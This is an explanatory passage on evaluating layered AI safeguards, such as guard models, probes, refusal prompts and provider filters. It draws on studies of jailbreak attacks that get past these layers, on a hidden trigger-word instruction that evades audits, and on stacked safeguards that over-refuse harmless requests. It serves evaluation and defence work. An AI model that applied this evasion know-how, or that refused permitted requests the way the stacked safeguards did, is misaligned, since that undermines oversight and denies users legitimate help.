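It would be cheaper still to test each safeguard separately and calculate how the combination will perform. If two layers each miss 30% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But layers may tend to miss the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

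joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0.6, the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216. The second layer then cuts misses from 30% to 21.6%, less than half the reduction it would give if the misses were independent.

The formula also helps interpret the interaction at the start of this section. Two independent layers that each stop 80 of 100 requests would together stop 96, giving an interaction of 96 − 160 = −64. Only 16 of the 80 requests in the original interaction come from the layers stopping exactly the same ones. The other 64 arise because no request can be stopped twice. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, notes that an interaction is always relative to the scale of the chosen measure.

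Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two open models, Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama-2-7B, which has much stronger safety training. The safeguards included a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two probes that read the protected model's internal activity, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. The main attack was a genetic search in the style of AutoDAN, run three times against 100 harmful goals. They distinguish three estimands that people tend to treat as one:

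- whether an attacker who writes new prompts for each safeguard reaches the same harmful goals past both
- whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards, which is what the formula needs
- how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack

On Vicuna, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared repeat attacks on the model with no safeguards, and those had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this average by more than 0.026, while the three comparisons behind it differed by up to 0.094. Some harmful goals are easier to reach than others, and adjusting for that removed 71% of the correlation. Without the undefended runs as a control, an evaluator would have mistaken a property of the model and the test set for weaknesses shared by the safeguards.

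For the second estimand, every safeguard faced the same 800 attack prompts. On Vicuna, exactly the same attacks succeeded against one of the probes as against a filter for unusual text (a correlation of 1), because neither blocked anything. On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the pattern of successful attacks was almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965). Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, which is another floor effect, so its block rate of 64% greatly overstates the protection it adds.

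### The assembled stack

On Vicuna, the guard model provided nearly all the protection, cutting successful attacks from 74% to 3%, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards. When each of the six was tested separately, the attacker got past all of them on 47.3% of the goals. Against the stack, the attacker succeeded on 57.3%. The best of the six alone allowed 64.7%, so the stack helped, but less than the separate tests suggested.

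Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the attacks could explain much of this one. Attacks on undefended Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time, and the results of two runs had a correlation of 0.62. The formula therefore gives about 67% of goals on which both runs would succeed. An evaluator who separately tested two safeguards that do nothing, and counted the goals on which attacks got past both, would predict a 67% success rate against the stack when the true rate is 74%. The two probes were like this on Vicuna, where neither blocked any of the attack prompts written against it. The predicted success rate for the pair was 67%, and the measured rate was 75%.

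The results for harmless requests are harder to dismiss. When tested one at a time on 100 harmless prompts, the seven safeguards refused 60 different prompts in total. If their refusals had been independent, the expected total would have been 80.8. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Chance in the attacks can't explain this, because these prompts involved no attack and the result was the same in all three runs.

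Even 80.8 is probably too high a prediction. Vicuna refuses 8% of the harmless prompts without any safeguards, and each safeguard's refusal rate includes those 8%, so the calculation counts them seven times. Counting them once gives about 68, so the assembled stack exceeds the prediction by even more. This is probably because two of the safeguards change what the model receives. One adds the prompt that encourages refusal, and the other replaces the request with altered copies and takes a vote on the answers. The model may refuse a request when both changes are made, even if it would answer with either one alone.

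The guard model's contribution also depended on the attack. The genetic search got past it 3% of the time, while an LLM-driven attack got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts per goal. Against most of the other safeguards, the LLM-driven attack did far worse than the genetic search. An evaluator who used only the genetic search would have overestimated how much of the protection the guard model could provide alone.

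## How to design a control that isolates one safeguard

Suppose a company runs a tutoring app for teenagers. The app uses an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, but the company pays a provider to host it. One line of the app's system prompt reads: "If a student mentions self-harm, pause the lesson, answer with care and suggest a trusted adult or a crisis line." To find out what that line does, an evaluator can work through eight steps:

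1. State the estimand.
2. List every layer and its setting in each arm.
3. Choose the arms, and the number of requests, that the question needs.
4. Verify that each layer is on or off as intended.
5. Run the arms interleaved, on one fixed model version.
6. Log which layer acted on each request.
7. Score the answers without knowing which arm they came from.
8. Report risky and harmless requests separately.

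The company shouldn't take the line away from real students, so the evaluator uses invented messages that clinicians have checked.

### The question and the list of layers

The evaluation could estimate how much adding the line changes the share of risky messages that get a suitable answer, with all the app's other current safeguards left on. In a risky message, a student talks about hurting themselves or asks how to do it. A suitable answer gives no information about methods and directs the student to a person or service that can help.

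In this test, a block by the provider's filter counts as an unsuitable answer unless the app shows something helpful in its place. Blocking a question about toxic gas gives the shop what it wants, but a student in distress whose message is blocked sees an error and gets no help. This could easily happen, since the default filter on Microsoft's Azure covers self-harm.

Writing down the estimand (the quantity the test is meant to estimate) before the test gives colleagues a chance to catch an easy mistake, which is measuring one thing and describing another. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their study described defences as failing "on the same inputs", although they had attacked each defence with different prompts.

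The list of layers depends on how the company gets its model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 security studies, describe several arrangements. With a public API, the provider controls the model, the software that runs it and the interface. In a private deployment, the customer controls or audits the environment. If a reseller stands between the two, the customer can't verify which model is answering without extra tools. The tutoring company uses a public API, so its list contains at least one unknown:

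| Layer | As deployed | Line deleted | Neutral replacement | Bare model, same provider | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm line | On | Off | Filler | Off | On in one run, off in another |
| Rest of the system prompt | On | On | On | Off | On |
| App's own check on answers | On | On | On | Off | On |
| Provider's filter and account checks | On | On | On | On | None |
| Text the provider may add | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
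| Model's safety training | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |

### Which comparison answers which question

For the neutral replacement, the evaluator could write: "If a student mentions homework, open the calendar, answer with dates and suggest a suitable time or a study plan." This matches the original line in structure and length (20 words). But it might lead the tutor to offer a distressed student a study plan, which would make the original line seem more effective than it is. Testing a second replacement on another subject would help rule that out.

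The bare model still has the provider's filter and its own safety training, and it lacks everything else in the company's prompt, such as the information that the users are teenagers.

The self-hosted model is useful only if the evaluator runs it twice, with and without the line. Comparing a single self-hosted run with the deployed app would mix the line's effect with the effects of every difference between the two hosts. For example, the provider may use a compressed version of the weights or different sampling settings.

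Suppose the arms give suitable answers to these shares of the risky messages (the numbers are invented):

| Arm | Blocked by the provider's filter | Suitable answers, of all risky messages |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 60% | 36.0% |
| Line deleted | 60% | 33.6% |
| Neutral replacement | 60% | 33.8% |
| Bare model, same provider | 60% | 28.0% |
| Self-hosted, with the line | None | 90.0% |
| Self-hosted, without the line | None | 84.0% |

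Each comparison then answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed and line deleted | What does the line add to the app as it runs? | 2.4 points |
| As deployed and neutral replacement | What does the line's content add, compared with this filler? | 2.2 points |
| As deployed and bare model | What do the company's prompt and checks add together? | 8.0 points |
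| Self-hosted with and without the line | What does the line add when no provider filter is running? | 6.0 points |
| Self-hosted with the line and as deployed | What do the provider's layers change, together with other differences between the hosts? | 54.0 points |

The line adds 2.4 points in the deployed app and 6.0 without the filter. The filter blocks 60% of the messages, so the line can improve answers only to the other 40%, and 40% of 6.0 is 2.4. The figures match exactly because the invented blocked messages are just like the rest, which may not be true of real ones.

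Without the self-hosted arms, the evaluator would know almost nothing about the line's effect when there is no filter. As in the earlier example with 100 requests, we don't know what would have happened with the blocked messages, so the hosted arms alone are consistent with any effect from −57.6 to 62.4 points.

The company's biggest problem is that the filter seems to be turning most distressed students away with an error, which has little to do with the line. If the app showed a crisis-line message whenever the filter blocked something, the blocked messages would count as suitably answered, and the deployed app would score 96% instead of 36%. The line would still add 2.4 points.

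Self-hosted results can also mislead in the other direction when the outcome measured is attack success. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* tested jailbreaks against safety filters and found that at least one filter could detect nearly all of them. Tests without filters may therefore have overestimated how well the attacks work in practice.

### How many messages the test needs

The evaluator sends each message to both arms, which makes a pair of answers. Most pairs have the same result with and without the line. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores those and compares the pairs that changed. Let b be the number of pairs with a suitable answer only when the line is present, and c the number with a suitable answer only when it's absent. The test statistic is:

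χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The result is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84.

To plan the test, the evaluator has to guess how many pairs will change. Let p₁ be the share that changes in the line's favour and p₂ the share that changes against it. For 5% significance and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, the number of pairs is about:

n = [1.96 √(p₁ + p₂) + 0.84 √(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

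Suppose that without a filter, 10% of pairs change in the line's favour and 4% against it. Then p₁ + p₂ is 0.14 and p₁ − p₂ is 0.06. The two terms in the bracket are 0.733 and 0.311, which add up to 1.044. Squaring that and dividing by 0.0036 gives about 303 pairs.

Now suppose the provider's filter stops 60% of the messages in both arms. Those pairs can't change, so the rates fall to 4% and 1.6%, and the formula gives about 761 pairs. The extra messages only replace the ones the filter stops. In both cases the evaluator can expect about 42 or 43 changed pairs, which provide the test's information.

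An evaluator who ran only 303 pairs with the filter on would expect about 12 changes in the line's favour and 5 against. The test statistic would be 49/17, or 2.9, which isn't significant. The chance of detecting the effect would be about 42%, so the evaluator would most likely conclude, wrongly, that the line does nothing. With a filter that stopped 99% of the messages, the evaluator would need about 30,500 pairs.

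These calculations assume that the filter stops messages whether or not the line would have mattered. If it mostly stops messages that the model would answer well anyway, more of the changed pairs remain and the evaluator needs fewer messages. A pilot with 100 pairs would give a rough idea.

The pilot should also include a second run of the arm without the line. Models often answer the same message differently from one run to the next, which produces changes in both directions unrelated to the line. If this random variation changed the result in another 5% of pairs in each direction, the rates without a filter would be 15% and 9%, and the required number would rise from 303 to 521.

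Finally, the formula counts independent messages, so twenty rewordings of one message should not be counted as twenty. A mixed model, a statistical model that can give each family of related messages its own baseline, accounts for this. In a 2026 report, AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends considering such models. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that mixed models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

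### Positive and negative controls

An evaluator can test whether a layer is running by sending positive controls, which are requests that should trigger that layer. A dashboard switch is weaker evidence. For example, the evaluator could choose ten messages that the provider's filter reliably blocks and send them in every arm. All ten should return the filter's code in the hosted arms, and none should in the self-hosted arms. To check that the system prompt reaches the model, the evaluator could briefly add a harmless instruction, such as ending every answer with the word "otter", and check whether the word appears.

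A positive control can also test the comparison as a whole. For example, the evaluator could replace the line with a much blunter one: "If a student mentions self-harm, reply only with the crisis-line message." If the share of suitable answers still doesn't change, the test was very unlikely to have detected the effect of the milder line. If the share rises sharply, the test has the assay sensitivity needed to interpret a null result, at least for large effects.

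Passing a positive control doesn't show that a layer can handle harder requests. One of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the attack prompts because the attack moved their scores into the range the probe classified as harmless.

Negative controls are outcomes that the safeguard shouldn't affect. In the tutoring app, one negative control is the share of algebra questions the tutor answers correctly. If that share differs clearly between the arms, either the line has an unexpected side effect or the arms differ in some other way. Another is the filter's block rate. If the filter blocks 66% of risky messages with the line and 60% without it, the 2.4 points no longer measure the model's response to the line alone.

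### Verifying the parts the company controls

The company can verify its own software more directly by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents of files. In practice, any change to a file changes its hash. The evaluator records the hashes of the prompt, the software and the self-hosted weights before the test and checks them again in each arm.

Judging an agent's answers alone is a poor substitute for this check. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered six parts of an AI agent one at a time, including its model, system prompt and tools. They judged its outputs on 120 tasks per condition, with three pairs of models and three runs for each pair. Fixed scoring rules accepted 88.6% of the outputs from altered agents, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. Some of that difference is general leniency, since GPT-5-nano also accepted more outputs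 from the unaltered agent (99.7% compared with 97.6%). Neither method could reliably detect an altered agent that still gave good answers.

Comparing hashes had to detect all six alterations because all six parts were on the list. Su and colleagues also changed things that weren't on the list. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, changed 33% of the outputs. Inserting an instruction through the chat template, which arranges the messages for the model, changed 78%. The hashes matched both times. Conversely, rewording the system prompt changed its hash but none of the agent's decisions.

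The list of hashes should cover the temperature and the chat template as well as the prompt. A mismatch is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't by itself prove that the safeguard behaves differently. The prompt hashes will differ because the prompts intentionally differ by one line. The evaluator can compare the two prompts directly to confirm that nothing else in them differs.

The company can't do any of this for the provider's model or filter. Cryptographic and hardware methods could in principle prove what a provider is running, but Zhou and colleagues found none that customers could adopt without the provider's cooperation.

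### Running the arms while the service may change

Interleaving the arms reduces confounding from changes the evaluator can't see. The evaluator sends each message to all the arms within a few minutes, in random order, and asks for a specific model version. If the provider updates its filter during the evaluation, the update affects all the hosted arms about equally.

It also makes sense to run the hosted arms from one account. With separate accounts, the provider might restrict only the one whose requests looked riskier, and the arms would then differ in their account checks too. A restriction on a shared account affects both arms, which can still mask the line's effect but is less likely to create a false one.

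Researchers have recently developed cheap ways to detect silent changes to a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* treats the problem as a two-stage hypothesis test, in which the evaluator queries the model at the start and again later, then tests whether it has stayed the same. Possible changes include further training, weight compression and system prompt edits.

Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the probabilities the model assigned. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token many times and compares the average log probabilities. The test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

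If the API returns only text, the evaluator can use a method from Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They repeatedly ask a service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites, so the pattern of choices works like a fingerprint. Miao and colleagues compare it with the pattern from a source they trust and calculate a p-value for each question. They then combine the p-values with the Cauchy combination test. With equal weights, the test works as follows:

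T = average of tan[(0.5 − p)π]

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

Suppose five questions give p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Then T is about 63.5 and the combined p-value is 0.005, which is still low even though only one question revealed a difference. In tests on 16 models, the method had high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

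Miao and colleagues designed the method to catch resellers that swap in a cheaper model. The tutoring evaluator could adapt it by using the first day's fingerprint as the trusted one. A daily check at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm in ten days, so a stricter threshold, such as 0.5%, is sensible.

An alarm could mean that the model, a hidden prompt or some other software around the model has changed. Miao and colleagues found that changes in settings could set off their test even when the model was the same. If an alarm occurs during an interleaved test, the evaluator can keep the data but report the results from before and after the alarm separately.

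The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence, because questions about letters and colours don't trigger a self-harm filter. Su and colleagues showed how much a check with harmless questions can miss by adding a hidden instruction to a model's system prompt that took effect only if the user's message contained a trigger word. The model made exactly the same decisions as before on ordinary tasks, but 81% of its outputs were harmful on 58 test requests with the trigger word.

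They also prove a limit on every test of this kind. Let ε be the average change in the distribution of answers to the test questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and N the number of requests. The chance of a correct alarm can exceed the chance of a false one by at most Nε. If ε is 0.001, the difference after 100 requests is at most 10 percentage points. If the change doesn't affect the answers, ε is zero and no number of requests will reveal it.

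The evaluator should therefore repeat the ten positive controls every day, along with ten messages that the filter normally lets through. If the filter becomes stricter, it may start blocking some of the messages it used to let through. The set has to stay small because repeated risky messages could make the provider restrict the account.

### Logging and scoring

For every request, the evaluator records the arm, the time, the returned model name, the finish reason and any action by the application's own checks. The evaluator can then tell which interventions came from the provider and which came from the application. A complete log can also help locate mistakes. *SAFESHIELD* tested a set of safeguards for small language models on 600 scenarios, and the system handled 102 of them differently than expected. The system's logs include each intermediate decision, so a developer can find where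 an error first became visible.

Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which arm they came from. Removing the labels may not be enough, because the line may lead the tutor to use phrases such as "trusted adult" that reveal the arm. A scorer's expectations are less likely to affect answers to narrow yes-or-no questions than an overall rating of how caring an answer is.

*Not the Same Protector*, a study of protective responses by language models, offers a coding scheme of this kind. A response counts as a medical directive if it tells the user to seek care, as in "you should get that looked at". Open questions, such as "do you need to see a doctor?", and expressions of sympathy, such as "that sounds really painful", are coded separately. One answer can receive several codes. The tutoring evaluator could similarly count "please tell an adult you trust today" as directing the student to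 help, but not "have you told anyone?"

A language model used as a judge may refuse to assess messages about self-harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate these refusals from the judge's verdicts. Counting refusals as "no harm found" would make the arms look safer than they are, especially the arm with more explicit answers.

The evaluator should report results for harmless messages separately and include some that resemble risky messages, such as an essay question about Ophelia's death or "this homework is killing me". Suppose the line makes the tutor interrupt none of 300 such messages. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is then 1 − 0.025^(1/300), or about 1.2%, so the evaluator can rule out frequent interruptions but not occasional ones.

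A combined score would depend on the mix of messages in the test, which may be very different from the mix in the app. Suppose 100 of 100,000 real messages are risky and 2,000 are harmless lookalikes. A gain of 2.4 points means two or three more suitable answers to risky messages. If the line also interrupts 5% of the lookalikes, it interrupts 100 lessons. The company might gladly accept that, given the stakes, but it needs both numbers to decide.

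### Testing account bans separately

Some safeguards are impractical to leave on during a test. For example, the test stops if the provider suspends the evaluator's account. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which describes a hypothetical developer and reports no measurements, the developer tests bans separately. Constant bans would leave the testers less time to look for ways around the other safeguards and would make the results more erratic.

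The main test, without real bans, gives the number of bans the developer would have imposed, and a second test gives the time that each one costs. The developer then converts everything into time. Suppose a person who wants to cause harm needs answers to r requests and makes Q requests a day. With a helpful-only model, this takes r/Q days. With safeguards, it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past them. The model assumes that the person is equally likely to succeed at either point:

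P(success after r/Q + E(r) days, with safeguards) = P(success after r/Q days, without them)

For example, 30 requests at three a day take 10 days without safeguards. Suppose we find in the main test that getting past the filters and refusals takes another 12 days and would have led to four bans. If we find in the second test that each ban delays the attempt by two days, the four bans add eight days. E(30) is then 12 + 8 = 20 days, and the whole attempt takes 10 + 20 = 30 days.

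Predictions from separate tests can be badly wrong when safeguards overlap or interfere. This design avoids part of the problem because the testers collect their would-be bans while the other safeguards are running, and only the delay each ban causes comes from the second test. But the sum still treats a ban as only a delay, whereas some people would give up after the first one and others would learn to be more careful.

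The developer also has to argue in the safety case that the safeguards in the test are a conservative proxy for those in use, meaning they don't make the service look safer than it is. In the example, the developer fixes newly found weaknesses every 24 hours in the real service, but in the test it does so every 24 hours or after every three successful requests. Faster fixes would normally make the safeguards look too good, but Clymer and colleagues call the change conservative because experts in their scenario believe that a novice gains nothing from more than three successful requests a day. If the experts are wrong, the test overstates how safe the service is.

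The tutoring company could ask its provider for the same arrangement, in which the provider takes no action against the test account but records each time it would have acted. If the provider refuses, the evaluator can at least report any warnings and stop the test if the account loses access.

### What to claim about a layer that nobody can see or disable

The evaluator often has to leave a layer running without knowing what it does. The test can still support a claim, but the claim has to describe the arms as they were actually run. The numbers below come from the invented tutoring example.

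| Arms run | Strongest supported claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed only | The app gave suitable answers to 36% of these messages | What any one safeguard contributed |
| As deployed and line deleted, with blocks invisible | Adding the line raised that share by 2.4 points, alongside whatever the provider was running | Whether hidden layers masked a larger effect or caused part of this one |
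| The same two arms, with blocks logged | As above, and the filter blocked 60% of messages in both arms | How the model would have answered the blocked messages |
| The same two arms and a neutral replacement | The line's content did 2.2 points better than this filler | Whether another filler would give the same result |
| As deployed and bare model | The company's prompt and checks together added 8.0 points | How much of that came from the line |
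| Self-hosted with and without the line | The line added 6.0 points on these weights with no provider filter | Whether the hosted model responds in the same way |
| Line on and off, with the filter on and off, on one hosted model | The line's effect with and without the filter, and the interaction between them | Results with other models or filters |

All these claims hold only if the evaluator interleaved the arms, had enough messages and found nothing wrong in the controls. They also need confidence intervals.

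Outsiders are usually in the situation described in the second row. The 2.4 points may include the line's effect on a hidden layer. That matters to a researcher who wants to recommend the line to other companies, but not to a company deciding whether to keep it in this app.

A null result needs careful interpretation. Suppose that 22 of 761 pairs change in the line's favour and 19 change against it. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 2.0. The evaluator can say that the line probably adds at most about 2 points to the app. The line could still be useful, because 2 points among all the messages would be 5 points among the 40% that reached the model.

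Sometimes the company can get only the hosted arms, for instance because the model isn't open-weight. The evaluator then can't fill in the last two rows, even by testing a different, open-weight model. That test would give some idea of whether such a line can work at all, so it is worth reporting as a separate result.

### What evaluators have to disclose

Of the current standards, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), gives the most direct guidance on describing a control arm. They wrote it for AI developers who publish chemical and biological benchmark results. Developers who follow it report the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during testing, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results from ablations or other test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues mention the concern that developers might report only results from models with safeguards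 applied, which would make the models look less dangerous than they would be if somebody bypassed the safeguards.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to companies whose models pose systemic risks, but not to a tutoring company that only builds on a model. Companies that sign it recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. They also acknowledge that the surrounding software can affect the result, which is a good reason to test a safeguard in the service where people use it. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must submit a report documenting their mitigations and any external evaluations before releasing a model.

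According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires companies to test models with methods that minimise under-elicitation, the failure to bring out abilities that a model has. This can happen, for example, when an evaluator mistakes a refusal for a lack of ability. A developer may therefore need one arm with the safeguards removed to measure the danger, and another with them in place to measure the protection.

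In January 2026, the US agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

Safeguard tests often fall outside such documents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes them from its best-practice document, along with tests of AI agents. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations and found that none covered service integrity from the customer's side, which roughly means that the service behaves like the model the customer is paying for and charges the published price. So a provider could follow all of them and still leave the tutoring company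 unable to confirm what was running during its test.

The company can still publish what it knows. Readers could see what the control arm contained from the table of layers and settings, including the entries marked "unknown". The company should add the model version, the dates, the number of runs, the results of the positive and negative controls, and separate figures for risky and harmless messages. Some details, such as the exact messages that get past a filter, could help people misuse the service. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details like these to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that party in the report.
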